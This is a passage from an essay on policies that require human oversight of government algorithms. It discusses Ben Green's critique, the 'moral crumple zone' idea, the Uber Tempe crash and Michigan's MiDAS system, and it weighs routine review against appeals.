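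Article 14 concerns the design and supervision of a system, whether or not anyone complains. Article 22 protects an individual from certain decisions and often gives her a way to challenge them, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be good at finding errors.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors reliably, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. The policies then make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official.

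The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person may absorb the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Although the driver was at fault, the company had her watch a machine that rarely needed her, a task people are known to do badly.

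Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Under this rule, before using MiDAS to accuse anyone, Michigan would have had to test whether investigators could recognise false fraud findings. Some breast screening programmes already have such evidence. For example, a London study measured how often arbitrators corrected errors and how often they overturned correct decisions.

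One reply is that even weak human recourse is better than none. If a computer wrongly accuses someone of fraud, she needs a person who can hear her explanation and cancel the debt. That official may also catch a mistake that a routine reviewer missed, because the accused can bring new evidence, such as weekly pay records the computer never had. Requiring proof in advance could also delay useful tools, and tests can't catch every error.

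This reply is persuasive about appeals, but less so about routine review. A reviewer who approves thousands of outputs with no new evidence may add little except the appearance of safety, so Green's demand for proof is reasonable for routine review. An agency could be required to provide that proof and still offer appeals. Appeals alone would leave many people unprotected, as the unchallenged false findings in Michigan showed.
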